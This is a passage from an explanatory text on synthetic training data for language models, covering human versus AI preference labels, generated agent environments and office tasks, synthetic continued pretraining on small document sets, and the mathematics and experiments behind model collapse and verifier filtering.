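Much of the advantage of synthetic data is its price. At equal numbers, the human conversations were at least competitive for two of the three models, but they cost about $13,000, compared with about $100 for the synthetic ones. Synthetic data could be cheaper still, because nearly all of the $1,068 spent on the full set of conversations went on collecting 32 votes per pair. With a single vote per pair, the set would have cost about $50, and that vote would have matched the majority 92% of the time.

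The study is less informative about whether people or AI models judge better, because the two kinds of data differ in their answers as well as their labels. Models trained on the synthetic set learned to imitate Tülu 3, a good modern assistant, while those trained on the human sets imitated whatever text people had happened to compare. The worst source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, illustrates the problem. It treats a Reddit comment as preferred if it got more votes than an earlier one, and all three models did worse after training on it than before. Those votes reflect jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness, and a forum comment doesn't read like an assistant's answer.

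The final judge was also a model, which might favour students trained on another model's choices. Banerjee and colleagues checked this by having two of the paper's authors label 50 comparisons for each task. On conversations, the judge agreed with the two people 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. These results are reassuring, but with 50 comparisons per task, each figure could easily be off by six points or more.

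Combining human and synthetic data didn't help. The researchers divided $13,000 between them, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic pairs were so cheap that even the 99% split bought 1.3 of them for every human pair. The average result never clearly beat the better single source, and for Llama's summaries every mixture won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. These mixtures simply pooled unrelated pairs, though. Liu and colleagues got much more from a small number of human labels by using them to correct the AI judges.

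Banerjee and colleagues used only small models, and their SFT stage just reused the preferred answers. Their results therefore don't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic demonstrations, reasoning or documents.

### Why laboratories still pay people

Human preference data is expensive and awkward to buy. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. At one to ten dollars a label, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The buyer throws out much of the early data because the instructions are still changing, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

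Companies that still pay for human labels rarely explain why, but there are some plausible reasons. The most useful comparisons seem to be between recent answers from the model in training, or one closely related to it, and no public dataset can supply human opinions of those answers. For Llama 2, for example, Meta collected human preferences in 14 rounds. People can also notice new faults that no judge prompt mentions, such as an irritating habit that appeared in the latest version of the model.

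Human labels can also be used to check the AI judges. Without its gold labels, Skywork's pipeline could not have identified where its reward model was wrong. A company with a billion users has more reason to do this checking than a university group aiming at a benchmark, because a small, consistent bias in the judge can affect every conversation.

Lambert points out that nobody has published a test of whether human data gives developers finer control over a product or a model's personality. The question can't be answered from public evidence, because no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and add human labels as the project grows.

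## Filling gaps in skills, subjects and languages

Preference training mainly helps a model choose among answers it can already write. If a model can't solve a type of problem, operate a piece of software or recall the facts it needs, developers have to give it examples that contain the missing skill or facts.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that knows its own rules on medicines. A developer would typically work through six steps:

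1. Find the gap by testing the model with and without the hospital's handbook. If it answers well only when it can read the handbook, it lacks the facts, not the ability to use them.
2. Collect a small real seed, such as the handbook and some questions that staff have asked.
3. Have a model generate many more examples from the seed.
4. Verify the examples and discard the bad ones.
5. Mix the rest with general data, so that the model keeps its other abilities.
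6. Test the trained model on real questions that played no part in generating the data.

The fourth step varies most by subject. A program can check a dose calculation, a developer can test an agent's task by running it, and a judge model can compare a statement with the handbook. But it may take a doctor to judge whether advice suits an unusual patient, and few developers can pay doctors to check thousands of examples.

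### Mathematics and code

Mathematics and code are the easiest subjects to check, using known answers for mathematics and unit tests for code, but neither check catches every error. A solution can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input the tests leave out. For its first large dataset, which had 114,000 questions, OpenThoughts used both checks to remove DeepSeek-R1's incorrect solutions.

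For OpenThoughts 3, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which decisions mattered. For each option, they made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They kept the best option, or one nearly as good that was easier to scale up, and then moved to the next decision. The rows below come from different subjects and stages, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

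| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best of 27: 38.8 | Worst of 27: 21.6 |
| Number of code sources | Top 2: 41.3 | Top 16: 36.4 |
| Answers to each science question | 16: 36.2 | 1: 35.0 |
| Which maths answers to keep | Random half: 41.6 | Half chosen from those a GPT model approved: 40.0 |
| Teacher for maths | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 41.6 |

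The source of the questions made the largest difference, but it didn't matter much whether people or models had written them. On the mathematics tests, the best model-written source led to a score of 58.8 and the best human-written source to 58.5. Adding more sources made the results worse, since each new source was weaker than the ones before it. Selecting harder questions helped. A model's difficulty ratings worked best for code, while keeping the questions to which a model gave the longest answers worked better for mathematics and science.

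The researchers varied the number of answers per question while keeping the total number of examples fixed. With sixteen answers per question, the training set had only about 2,000 distinct questions, yet the student did at least as well as with one answer to each of 31,600 questions. This helps developers who have run out of good questions, because a teacher can keep producing new solutions to the old ones.

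Filtering the answers didn't help in any subject, possibly because it removes more hard examples than easy ones. A solution with a wrong final number may also contain pages of sound reasoning that filtering discards. The result is weaker evidence about exact checks, which compare an answer with a known one instead of relying on a judge model's approval. Verifiers remain essential in reinforcement learning, where a wrong score directly rewards a wrong answer.

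QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though R1 did better on several of the tests, by as much as 23% on one. The experiments don't show why. QwQ's way of working through a problem may be easier for a small model to copy.

The finished dataset had 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, a test that Guha and colleagues had kept out of their earlier experiments. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 38%. The new model also did better on 10 of the other 11 tests. The exception was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, and practice at reasoning doesn't teach a model facts it lacks.

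### Environments for agents

An agent needs more than questions and answers to learn from. *FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes agent training data as records that link a user's request with descriptions of the available tools, the agent's calls to those tools, and the results of those calls. To produce such records, a developer needs an environment, meaning the software and files that the agent works on. Companies can seldom offer their real systems as environments, for business and legal reasons.

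Developers therefore generate environments too. For its Agent World Model project, the data company Snowflake used a pipeline to generate 1,000 environments, each with a working database, a set of tools and a way to verify the result. A language model can simulate the software instead, but that is slower, and the model may return made-up results. Working software also makes large-scale reinforcement learning practical. Snowflake ran 1,024 copies of its environments at each training step.

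Generated action records don't always become training data. NVIDIA's *Generating Training Data*, a tutorial for a simulated office with 27 tools, has a model write requests and then simulate an agent carrying them out. The simulation is used only to filter out poor requests. An agent then attempts the remaining requests in the office software itself, and the records of those attempts are used for training.

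The databases inside an environment also need believable contents. In *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026), an agent creates the records using the software's own functions, which reject anything that breaks the rules. An airline system, for instance, can block a second sale of the same seat. The resulting data satisfied every rule in all ten test environments. When agents instead created records from the structure of the airline database, 82% of their attempts failed.

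However, valid records aren't necessarily realistic. Ghosh's method scored 0.88 for how closely the values in each field matched the intended distribution, but this score is based on each field separately, so it can miss unlikely combinations of values.

### Building office tasks step by step

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, built 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations. In one example, an agent has to recommend a supplier of shipping cartons. The pipeline works like this:

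1. A model writes a request that someone in a particular job might make. It starts from a list of occupations, a description of skills, or a document that a professional has produced. A review by a model removes implausible requests.
2. A planning model works backwards from the finished product. To recommend a supplier, the agent has to compare total costs, which depend on forecast demand and each supplier's prices. The plan records where the agent will find each fact and which results it must work out for itself.
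3. Another model collects real files and writes any that are missing, such as a PDF containing the forecasts and price quotations. Programs check the number and type of files, and a model checks that their contents fit together.
4. A test agent attempts the task without seeing the plan and reports anything that makes it impossible. In the carton example, the files might leave out one supplier's freight charge of $0.15 per carton.
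5. A model repairs the files. A separate review rejects any repair that gives away the answer or removes the difficult part of the work. The test agent then starts again, and the pipeline discards tasks that still don't work after a set number of repairs.
6. The teacher, GLM-5.3, attempts each remaining task from the beginning. Its record becomes training data unless it keeps repeating itself or fails to produce a substantial piece of work.

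The average record contains 63 tool calls and about 136,000 tokens. Most of the checks test whether the task is possible rather than whether the teacher's recommendation is right. The researchers compared several attempts and selected among them only for the longest 5% of tasks. Office tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so this pipeline has no equivalent of a unit test.

The researchers compared three versions of the pipeline by training Qwen3.6 35B on 5,000 tasks from each. They measured the results with Elo ratings, which rescale Bradley-Terry scores so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Before this training, the model had a rating of 879.

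| | Plan covers files only | Plan traces each fact | Same plan, then repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict each other | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| Agent can't derive a result it needs | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| Files reveal the answer or allow a shortcut | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Student's Elo rating | 1245 | 1293 | 1326 |

The repairs look very effective, but the test agent that guided them also reported the remaining defects. The students' ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that planning and repair together added 81 points to the 366 already gained with the least careful version. The student learned a lot from flawed examples, as with Self-Instruct. The 33 points from repair alone could be partly due to chance, since Zeng and colleagues' ratings for similar students have margins of error of about ±27 points.

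With all 112,686 tasks, the student reached 1565, not far below its teacher's 1646. The gains shrank as the dataset grew. The first 5,000 tasks added 447 points, while expanding the dataset from 75,000 to about 110,000 tasks added only 13. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, another test of office work, the student's score rose from 7 to 21, still below the teacher's 31. Judge models scored much of this work, so some of the improvement may reflect polished presentation.

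The student first learned to work longer, then to work more efficiently. It took an average of 25 turns per task before training, 163 after training on 2,000 tasks, and 86 after training on the full set. After 2,000 tasks, 22% of its attempts reached the 250-turn limit, compared with 3% after the full set. A developer who tried only a small dataset might wrongly conclude that this kind of training makes agents slow.

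Here, the stronger teacher was clearly better. Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash redo 30,000 of the tasks, and the student trained on its records reached 1248, compared with 1483 for the student trained on GLM-5.3's records of the same tasks. Even 5,000 tasks with GLM-5.3 as the teacher gave a better result than 30,000 with DeepSeek. This is consistent with the OpenThoughts result, because a model's test scores are only a rough guide to how well it teaches. A developer can compare candidate teachers by training on a small sample from each.

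### Agent records in midtraining

Developers can use these records in midtraining as well as SFT. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, added a midtraining stage to two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. About two-thirds of the text came from programmers' work, such as whole code repositories, proposed changes and build logs. Another 20% repeated the models' pretraining data to protect their general abilities, and 5% was other long text.

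Agent records made up only 10% of the data. NVIDIA kept the best ones for SFT and used the others here, including those from older teachers. The models trained only on the agent's own writing, not on the output of its tools. In an earlier test, including the tool output lowered the share of programming problems solved after SFT from 38% to 28%.

To measure the effect of midtraining, the researchers gave models with and without it the same SFT, on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters.

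| Midtraining tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

In the three SWE-bench tests, an agent fixes problems in existing software, and in Terminal-Bench it works at a command line. Results for the larger model, with 120 billion parameters, were less consistent. Midtraining raised its score on DeepSWE, a test with longer tasks, from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro scores fell by one or two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so such small differences may be due to chance.

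The synthetic agent records produced most of the improvement. In a separate experiment with 100 billion midtraining tokens, the smaller model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified without midtraining, 60.5% after midtraining without agent records, and 63.5% after midtraining with them. The advantage was larger across six harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, where the average figures were 48.1%, 49.9% and 59.8%. The records came from more than ten harnesses, which may explain why the model adapted better to unfamiliar ones.

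Midtraining may not be the best stage for these records, since Singhal and colleagues didn't compare it with spending the same number of extra tokens on SFT. They kept the share of agent records low because midtraining mostly on them would have been much like longer SFT, and other research suggests that very long SFT leaves a model with less to gain from reinforcement learning.

General ability can also suffer, even with 20% of the old data mixed in. The smaller model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 79.7% to 61.7% after training on 100 billion tokens at the learning rate later used for it. A lower rate almost avoided this but gave smaller gains in agent work. SFT might restore some of the lost mathematical ability, but a developer who tested only programming wouldn't notice the loss.

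### Learning facts from a few documents

A model can be trained on a fact and still fail to recall it. Models generally need training text that states a fact in hundreds or thousands of different ways, but a hospital handbook may state a rule only once. Developers can collect more text on widely covered subjects, as with MediTron, a family of medical models trained on 46.7 billion tokens. If a subject is private or obscure, they have to create the varied text themselves.

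Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, using 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. They first confirmed that the gap was in knowledge by showing that GPT-4 answered 51% of the questions correctly without the text and 86% with it.

EntiGraph has two steps. A model first lists the important people, places and ideas in a document. Then, with the document in its prompt, it writes about how two or three of them are related. Twenty items give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a single article can yield 1,330 new articles, each with a different focus. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as much text as in the original documents.

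The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on the new text, mixed with some general web data. They compared this training with retrieval, in which software searches the original documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

| Llama 3 8B | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training or retrieval | 39.5% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Retrieval only | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

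Training on synthetic text gave 80% of the benefit of retrieval, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Training on only the original books made the model slightly worse. Simple paraphrases helped, but their benefit grew more slowly as the amount of text increased.

GPT-4 already knew more about these books than Llama did, so some of the gain might have come from GPT-4's knowledge rather than the documents. But in later experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model also improved when trained on text it had generated itself, so GPT-4's knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

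### Why rewriting a fact helps

EntiGraph adds no new facts to the documents. Suppose one page of the hospital handbook lists lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor, and another tells staff to consult a pharmacist before giving ibuprofen to anyone on an ACE inhibitor. A model can memorise both pages without learning what to do when a patient on lisinopril asks for ibuprofen. An article about both drugs makes the connection explicit. Training a model on "A is B" can also fail to teach it "B is A". Articles that state the fact in both directions reduce this problem.

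Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this idea. Documents state some links between items, and other links follow from chains of stated ones. The language model learns only the links that appear explicitly in its training text. If each new article has a probability a of stating a particular missing link, the chance that the link has appeared after t articles is 1 − (1 − a)^t. If a is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 articles, 87% after 200 and 98% after 400.

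Some links are easier to reach than others, so the total is a mixture of such curves:

accuracy ≈ p + C × (1 − the average of (1 − a)^t over the missing links),

where p is the share of links stated in the documents and C is the further share that follows from them. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then by roughly equal amounts each time the quantity of text doubles, and finally levels off. This curve closely fits the measured results up to 455 million tokens. It also implies a limit, because no number of articles can supply a fact that doesn't follow from the originals.

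### New facts and made-up ones

Training on unfamiliar facts can also teach a model to make things up. Suppose an SFT example asks which ward handles lithium prescriptions and gives the answer "Ward 7", a fact the model has never encountered. The model can reduce its loss by memorising that fact or by becoming more willing to name a ward whenever someone asks. The second change will produce confident wrong answers about other medicines. Gudibande and colleagues gave the same warning about imitating ChatGPT.

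In Yang and colleagues' tests, the form of the training text affected how accurately models summarised the books from memory. GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the original. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original books mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more claims that were both true and important, with only a small rise in false ones. In a smaller test with equal amounts of training text, the EntiGraph model also made fewer false claims than a model trained on paraphrases.

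Both models had trained on equally unfamiliar books, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the errors. Variety probably helps because a model has to learn a fact, not just memorise one sentence, to predict it in many different articles. Developers can also include questions whose answers aren't in the handbook, where the right response is to say so.

### Catching up with retrieval

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same books to compare EntiGraph with paraphrasing, generated questions and answers, and a method in which the model invents its own strategies for rewriting a text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens. Every method's gains levelled off, and the best method stayed 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator improved the documents but barely changed the results from questions and answers.

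They then mixed questions and documents in equal parts. Accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, a relative improvement of 2.6% over retrieval. Documents seem to supply facts, while questions with explained answers give the model practice in recalling them. When the researchers combined documents about the books with questions about unrelated medical texts, the model still did better than with documents alone. Questions about the right books worked better still, so they must also have taught some facts.

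Rewritten documents tended to dwell on the same topics, so the researchers also gave the generator a different question to focus on each time. This raised the advantage over retrieval to 4.4%. Across three subjects and two models, the full recipe beat retrieval in five of six cases. The exception was Qwen3 8B on financial documents. Adding retrieval to the trained models gave a 9.1% relative gain over retrieval alone.

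A simple method may be enough. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generating a large amount of text from a few carefully written prompts outperformed several more elaborate methods. Using reinforcement learning to improve the generator helped with small amounts of data, but the text became repetitive as the amount grew.

Retrieval still has practical advantages. To match it through training, a 14-billion-parameter model needed an estimated 102 times as much synthetic text as original text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed an estimated 813 times as much. If the hospital changes one rule, retrieval needs only the new page, while a trained model needs new text and more training, and may still output the old rule. Training makes more sense for a large body of knowledge that rarely changes, ideally combined with retrieval.

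### Medicine

Medicine was one of the subjects Han and colleagues tested. They generated training text from 400 medical documents averaging 12,000 tokens each, and both of their models beat retrieval on 400 questions about the documents. This shows that a model can learn the contents of a set of medical documents, but not that synthetic patient records can replace real ones in teaching a model to treat patients whose records it has never seen.

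Rare cases are the main difficulty. If a drug reaction appears in one of every 1,000 patient records, a random seed of 400 records has a 67% chance of containing no examples. Generating 400,000 records from that seed won't recover the reaction unless the generator learned about it from other data. If one seed record does contain it, the synthetic versions may all resemble the same patient. A student model trained on hundreds of variations on one elderly man could learn that the reaction affects only elderly men.

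Checks on the overall distribution may miss such problems. Synthetic records could have the right shares of children and blood pressure medicines, but list those medicines for the wrong patients. Software that enforces rules, as in Ghosh's method, can block impossible combinations but not merely unlikely ones.

To compare real and synthetic records fairly, a developer would train one copy of a model on each, using the same number of records, then test both copies on real patients from a different hospital. The developer would also need to report results for rare conditions separately. If patients with these conditions make up 1% of the test, a model can get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

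### Languages with little text

In a language with few speakers online, both the seed data and the checks can be weak, but some verifiers still work. A dosage problem has the same answer in Faroese or Wolof as in English, and a unit test doesn't depend on the language of the instructions. A developer can therefore translate mathematics and programming problems, have a model solve them in the new language, and check the results automatically.

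Those checks don't show whether the sentences sound natural. A generator that is weak in a language may follow English phrasing word for word, and a judge model may have the same weakness. Translated prompts also still reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. A dataset might contain thousands of questions about American tax forms and none about a local school system.

Having a model write instructions for existing documents, as Li, Yu and colleagues did in English, looks better suited to this problem than translation. The documents serve as the answers and were written by speakers of the language, so the model's grammatical errors affect only the prompts. The method needs enough suitable documents, and news reports or religious texts won't show a model how people make everyday requests, such as asking for help with a sore knee. For these, a developer could pay speakers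 to write a few hundred examples and keep some for testing. The developer could then train one model on the remaining human examples and another on those plus synthetic ones, and have speakers compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, to find out whether the synthetic text helps.

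## Training repeatedly on model output

One round of synthetic data can leave out rare cases, such as a drug reaction missing from the seed records. If a developer trains a new model on that data and uses it to generate the next dataset, that dataset will lack the same cases and others as well. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy "model collapse." Its severity depends mainly on whether the original data stays in the training set and whether anything outside the model checks the output.

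### A bell curve that narrows

Suppose a model is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). In each generation, someone draws n numbers from the current model, estimates the mean and variance from them, and uses these estimates to define the next model.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the one that makes the sample most probable, is s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the sample's own mean. To find its expected size, split the squared distances from the true mean:

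Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n draws has variance σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, so the expected value of s² is (1 − 1/n)σ². After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ².

| Numbers drawn per generation | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
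| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the starting variance, so the variance tends to shrink over many generations. In a few runs it grows enough to keep the average across runs constant, while in nearly all the others it shrinks. With 100 draws per generation, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations when dividing by n − 1, and about 13% when dividing by n.

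Text resembles a long list of items, some common and some rare. An item with probability q is missing from n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the item is expected to appear once, this probability is about 37%, however large the dataset. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives a missing item a probability of zero, so the item can never return. If each new model is trained this way on the previous model's output, eventually only one item is left, and each item's chance of remaining equals its original share.

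Total collapse takes a very long time when datasets are large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But the rarest items start disappearing in the first generation, so anyone who depends on them could be affected much sooner.

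### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They attribute both to three sources of error that build up over generations: finite samples, models too limited to represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

To test this on text, they fine-tuned Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation of the model on these predictions and continued the process for nine generations.

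Fine-tuning on real articles lowered the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Training only on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each generation of the model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with somewhat muddled sentences about church architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Later generations wrote less varied text with more errors. More of their output was very likely under the first model, and more of it was text that the first model would almost never have produced.

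Some of the narrowing came from the researchers' use of beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and returns the most probable one. Even a perfect model would have produced too little unusual text this way. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled. The experiment shows that collapse can happen quickly in a small model under these conditions, but developers rarely throw away all their original data.

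### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared training each generation of a model on new synthetic data alone and training it on that data plus everything already collected. They first worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

The first model learns from T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It deviates from the true rule by e₁, and its expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). This model then labels a new batch of examples, and the noise in those labels adds a further deviation e₂, so a second model trained only on this batch is off by e₁ + e₂. After n generations, the deviation is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Because these n terms are independent and equally large on average, the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

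If the developer keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/n of the data and shifts the fit by only eₙ/n. The expected squared error is then the first model's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time.

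| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the data from every generation prevents the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic data still does harm in this example. After 100 generations, the model has 100 times as much data as the first model, but its error is 63% larger. If all that data were real, its error would be about a hundredth of the first model's.

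In the language experiments, the researchers trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple stories. Test loss rose when they replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they kept it. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets still made the models worse, but more slowly, as in the regression.

The "real" data in these experiments was synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The results therefore show the value of keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it. They are less informative about the web, which contains far more rare material than stories for small children do.

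Results were less reassuring in an experiment with photographs of faces. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the earlier data with model output, the model ended up producing essentially one face. When they kept the earlier data, the model preserved broad variation, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses, and its test error still rose slowly.

### When a small share stops progress

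Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when the dataset keeps growing but a fixed share of it is synthetic. They also used linear regression. For a large number of examples n, the error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where p is the synthetic share and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic labelling rule and the true one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The table uses 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.5, and gives errors in millionths.

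| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 150 | 5,100 |
| 100 million | 1 | 51 | 5,001 |

The 1% synthetic share makes almost no difference at 10,000 examples, but at 100 million it makes the error 51 times as large as it would be without synthetic data. A small synthetic share can therefore stop a model from improving as the dataset grows, without making it worse.

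The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues had a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model generate stories, then mixed them with the original stories in different proportions. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from adding training data. The researchers expected an eventual plateau based on their theory.

This result and the bounded one are compatible because they make different assumptions:

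| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of generations | The total number of examples |
| Real data | One fixed batch, always kept | A fixed share of the growing total |
| Error in the synthetic data | New random noise in each generation | A fixed difference from the true rule |
| Question | Does the error grow without limit? | Does the error keep falling towards zero? |
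| Answer | No | No |

The size of c² determines how much the second result matters. If a teacher model fitted to earlier data produces the synthetic labels, c² is the teacher's error. With a 10% synthetic share, the floor is then 0.1², or one hundredth, of the teacher's error, so it limits the student only once the student is far more accurate than the teacher. With an entirely synthetic dataset, the floor equals the teacher's error, so the student can't become more accurate than the teacher.

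Researchers define "collapse" differently, which has made their results look more contradictory than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error and the loss of rare cases. One group called it collapse when an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited that group's graph of the error as evidence that keeping the data avoids collapse.

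Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data to lose some rare material, but not to decline catastrophically. Schaeffer also co-led the study of accumulating data, so this isn't an independent assessment of that study. Distinguishing between losing rare material and catastrophic decline is still useful, because a model can lose the cases that few people ask about while its average test score stays level.

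### Information from outside the model

Giving all the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem Dohmatob and colleagues describe. In their analysis, the best weight for synthetic data was close to zero when real data was plentiful. A verifier can do better because it treats good and bad examples differently. A program that runs a piece of code and rejects it adds information about the code that the model's own probabilities didn't contain, as does a person who rejects a wrong medical answer.

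Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a verifier has to be in a simple case with two possible labels. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct examples and ψ of the wrong ones. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data when

(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a filter, correct and wrong examples are equally likely to be kept, so the generator must be right more than half the time. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones raises the tolerable error rate from 50% to 75%. With unlimited data, their model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below the threshold and perfectly wrong if it is above.

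This sharp change depends on the simple setting, but the formula shows why a judge that shares the generator's mistakes, as in the ibuprofen example, helps little. Where the two share a mistake, ψ is larger than φ, so filtering lowers the error rate the student can tolerate.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of matrices, a problem whose answers a program can check. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems. But the model's own probabilities did not reliably identify the accurate candidates, and the candidate with the highest probability was accurate for only 19.2% of problems.

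New models trained on as many as 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator. Removing every wrong answer nearly doubled the accuracy. Even a verifier that let through about half of the wrong answers was enough to match the generator. Because the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, the formula would have required a stricter verifier. The formula is therefore only a rough guide outside the simple case.

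A second experiment, on news summaries, shows that a stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They tried three ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on:

- Comparing them with the professional summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth even beat training on all the professional summaries.
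- Keeping those to which Llama 2 itself gave the highest probability produced a model better than the generator.
- Keeping those preferred by a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as choosing at random.

Llama 2's success at choosing its own data seems to conflict with the matrix experiment. According to the researchers, it succeeded because it was choosing among articles as well as summaries, and most of the articles were new to it. It tended to pick articles it could summarise easily. Outside information can therefore enter through new prompts, even when no outsider checks the answers. The first method is less practical than it looks, because a developer who already had a professional summary of every article would have little need for synthetic ones.

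### Rounds of post-training

Developers often repeat post-training on a model's own selected answers, and reinforcement learning does this continuously. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, shows that a model can improve greatly in mathematics by learning from its own attempts when something outside the model checks the results. Human preferences can also provide this check, as they did in Meta's 14 rounds of data collection for Llama 2.

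Selection can also reduce variety much faster than random sampling does. *Spend Wisely* (2025), which studies how to divide a budget among rounds of selection and training, uses normal distributions as an introductory example. In a simpler version, suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round, a developer keeps the better half of a very large sample of answers and fits a new bell curve to that half.

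| Round | Average quality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 0.08 |

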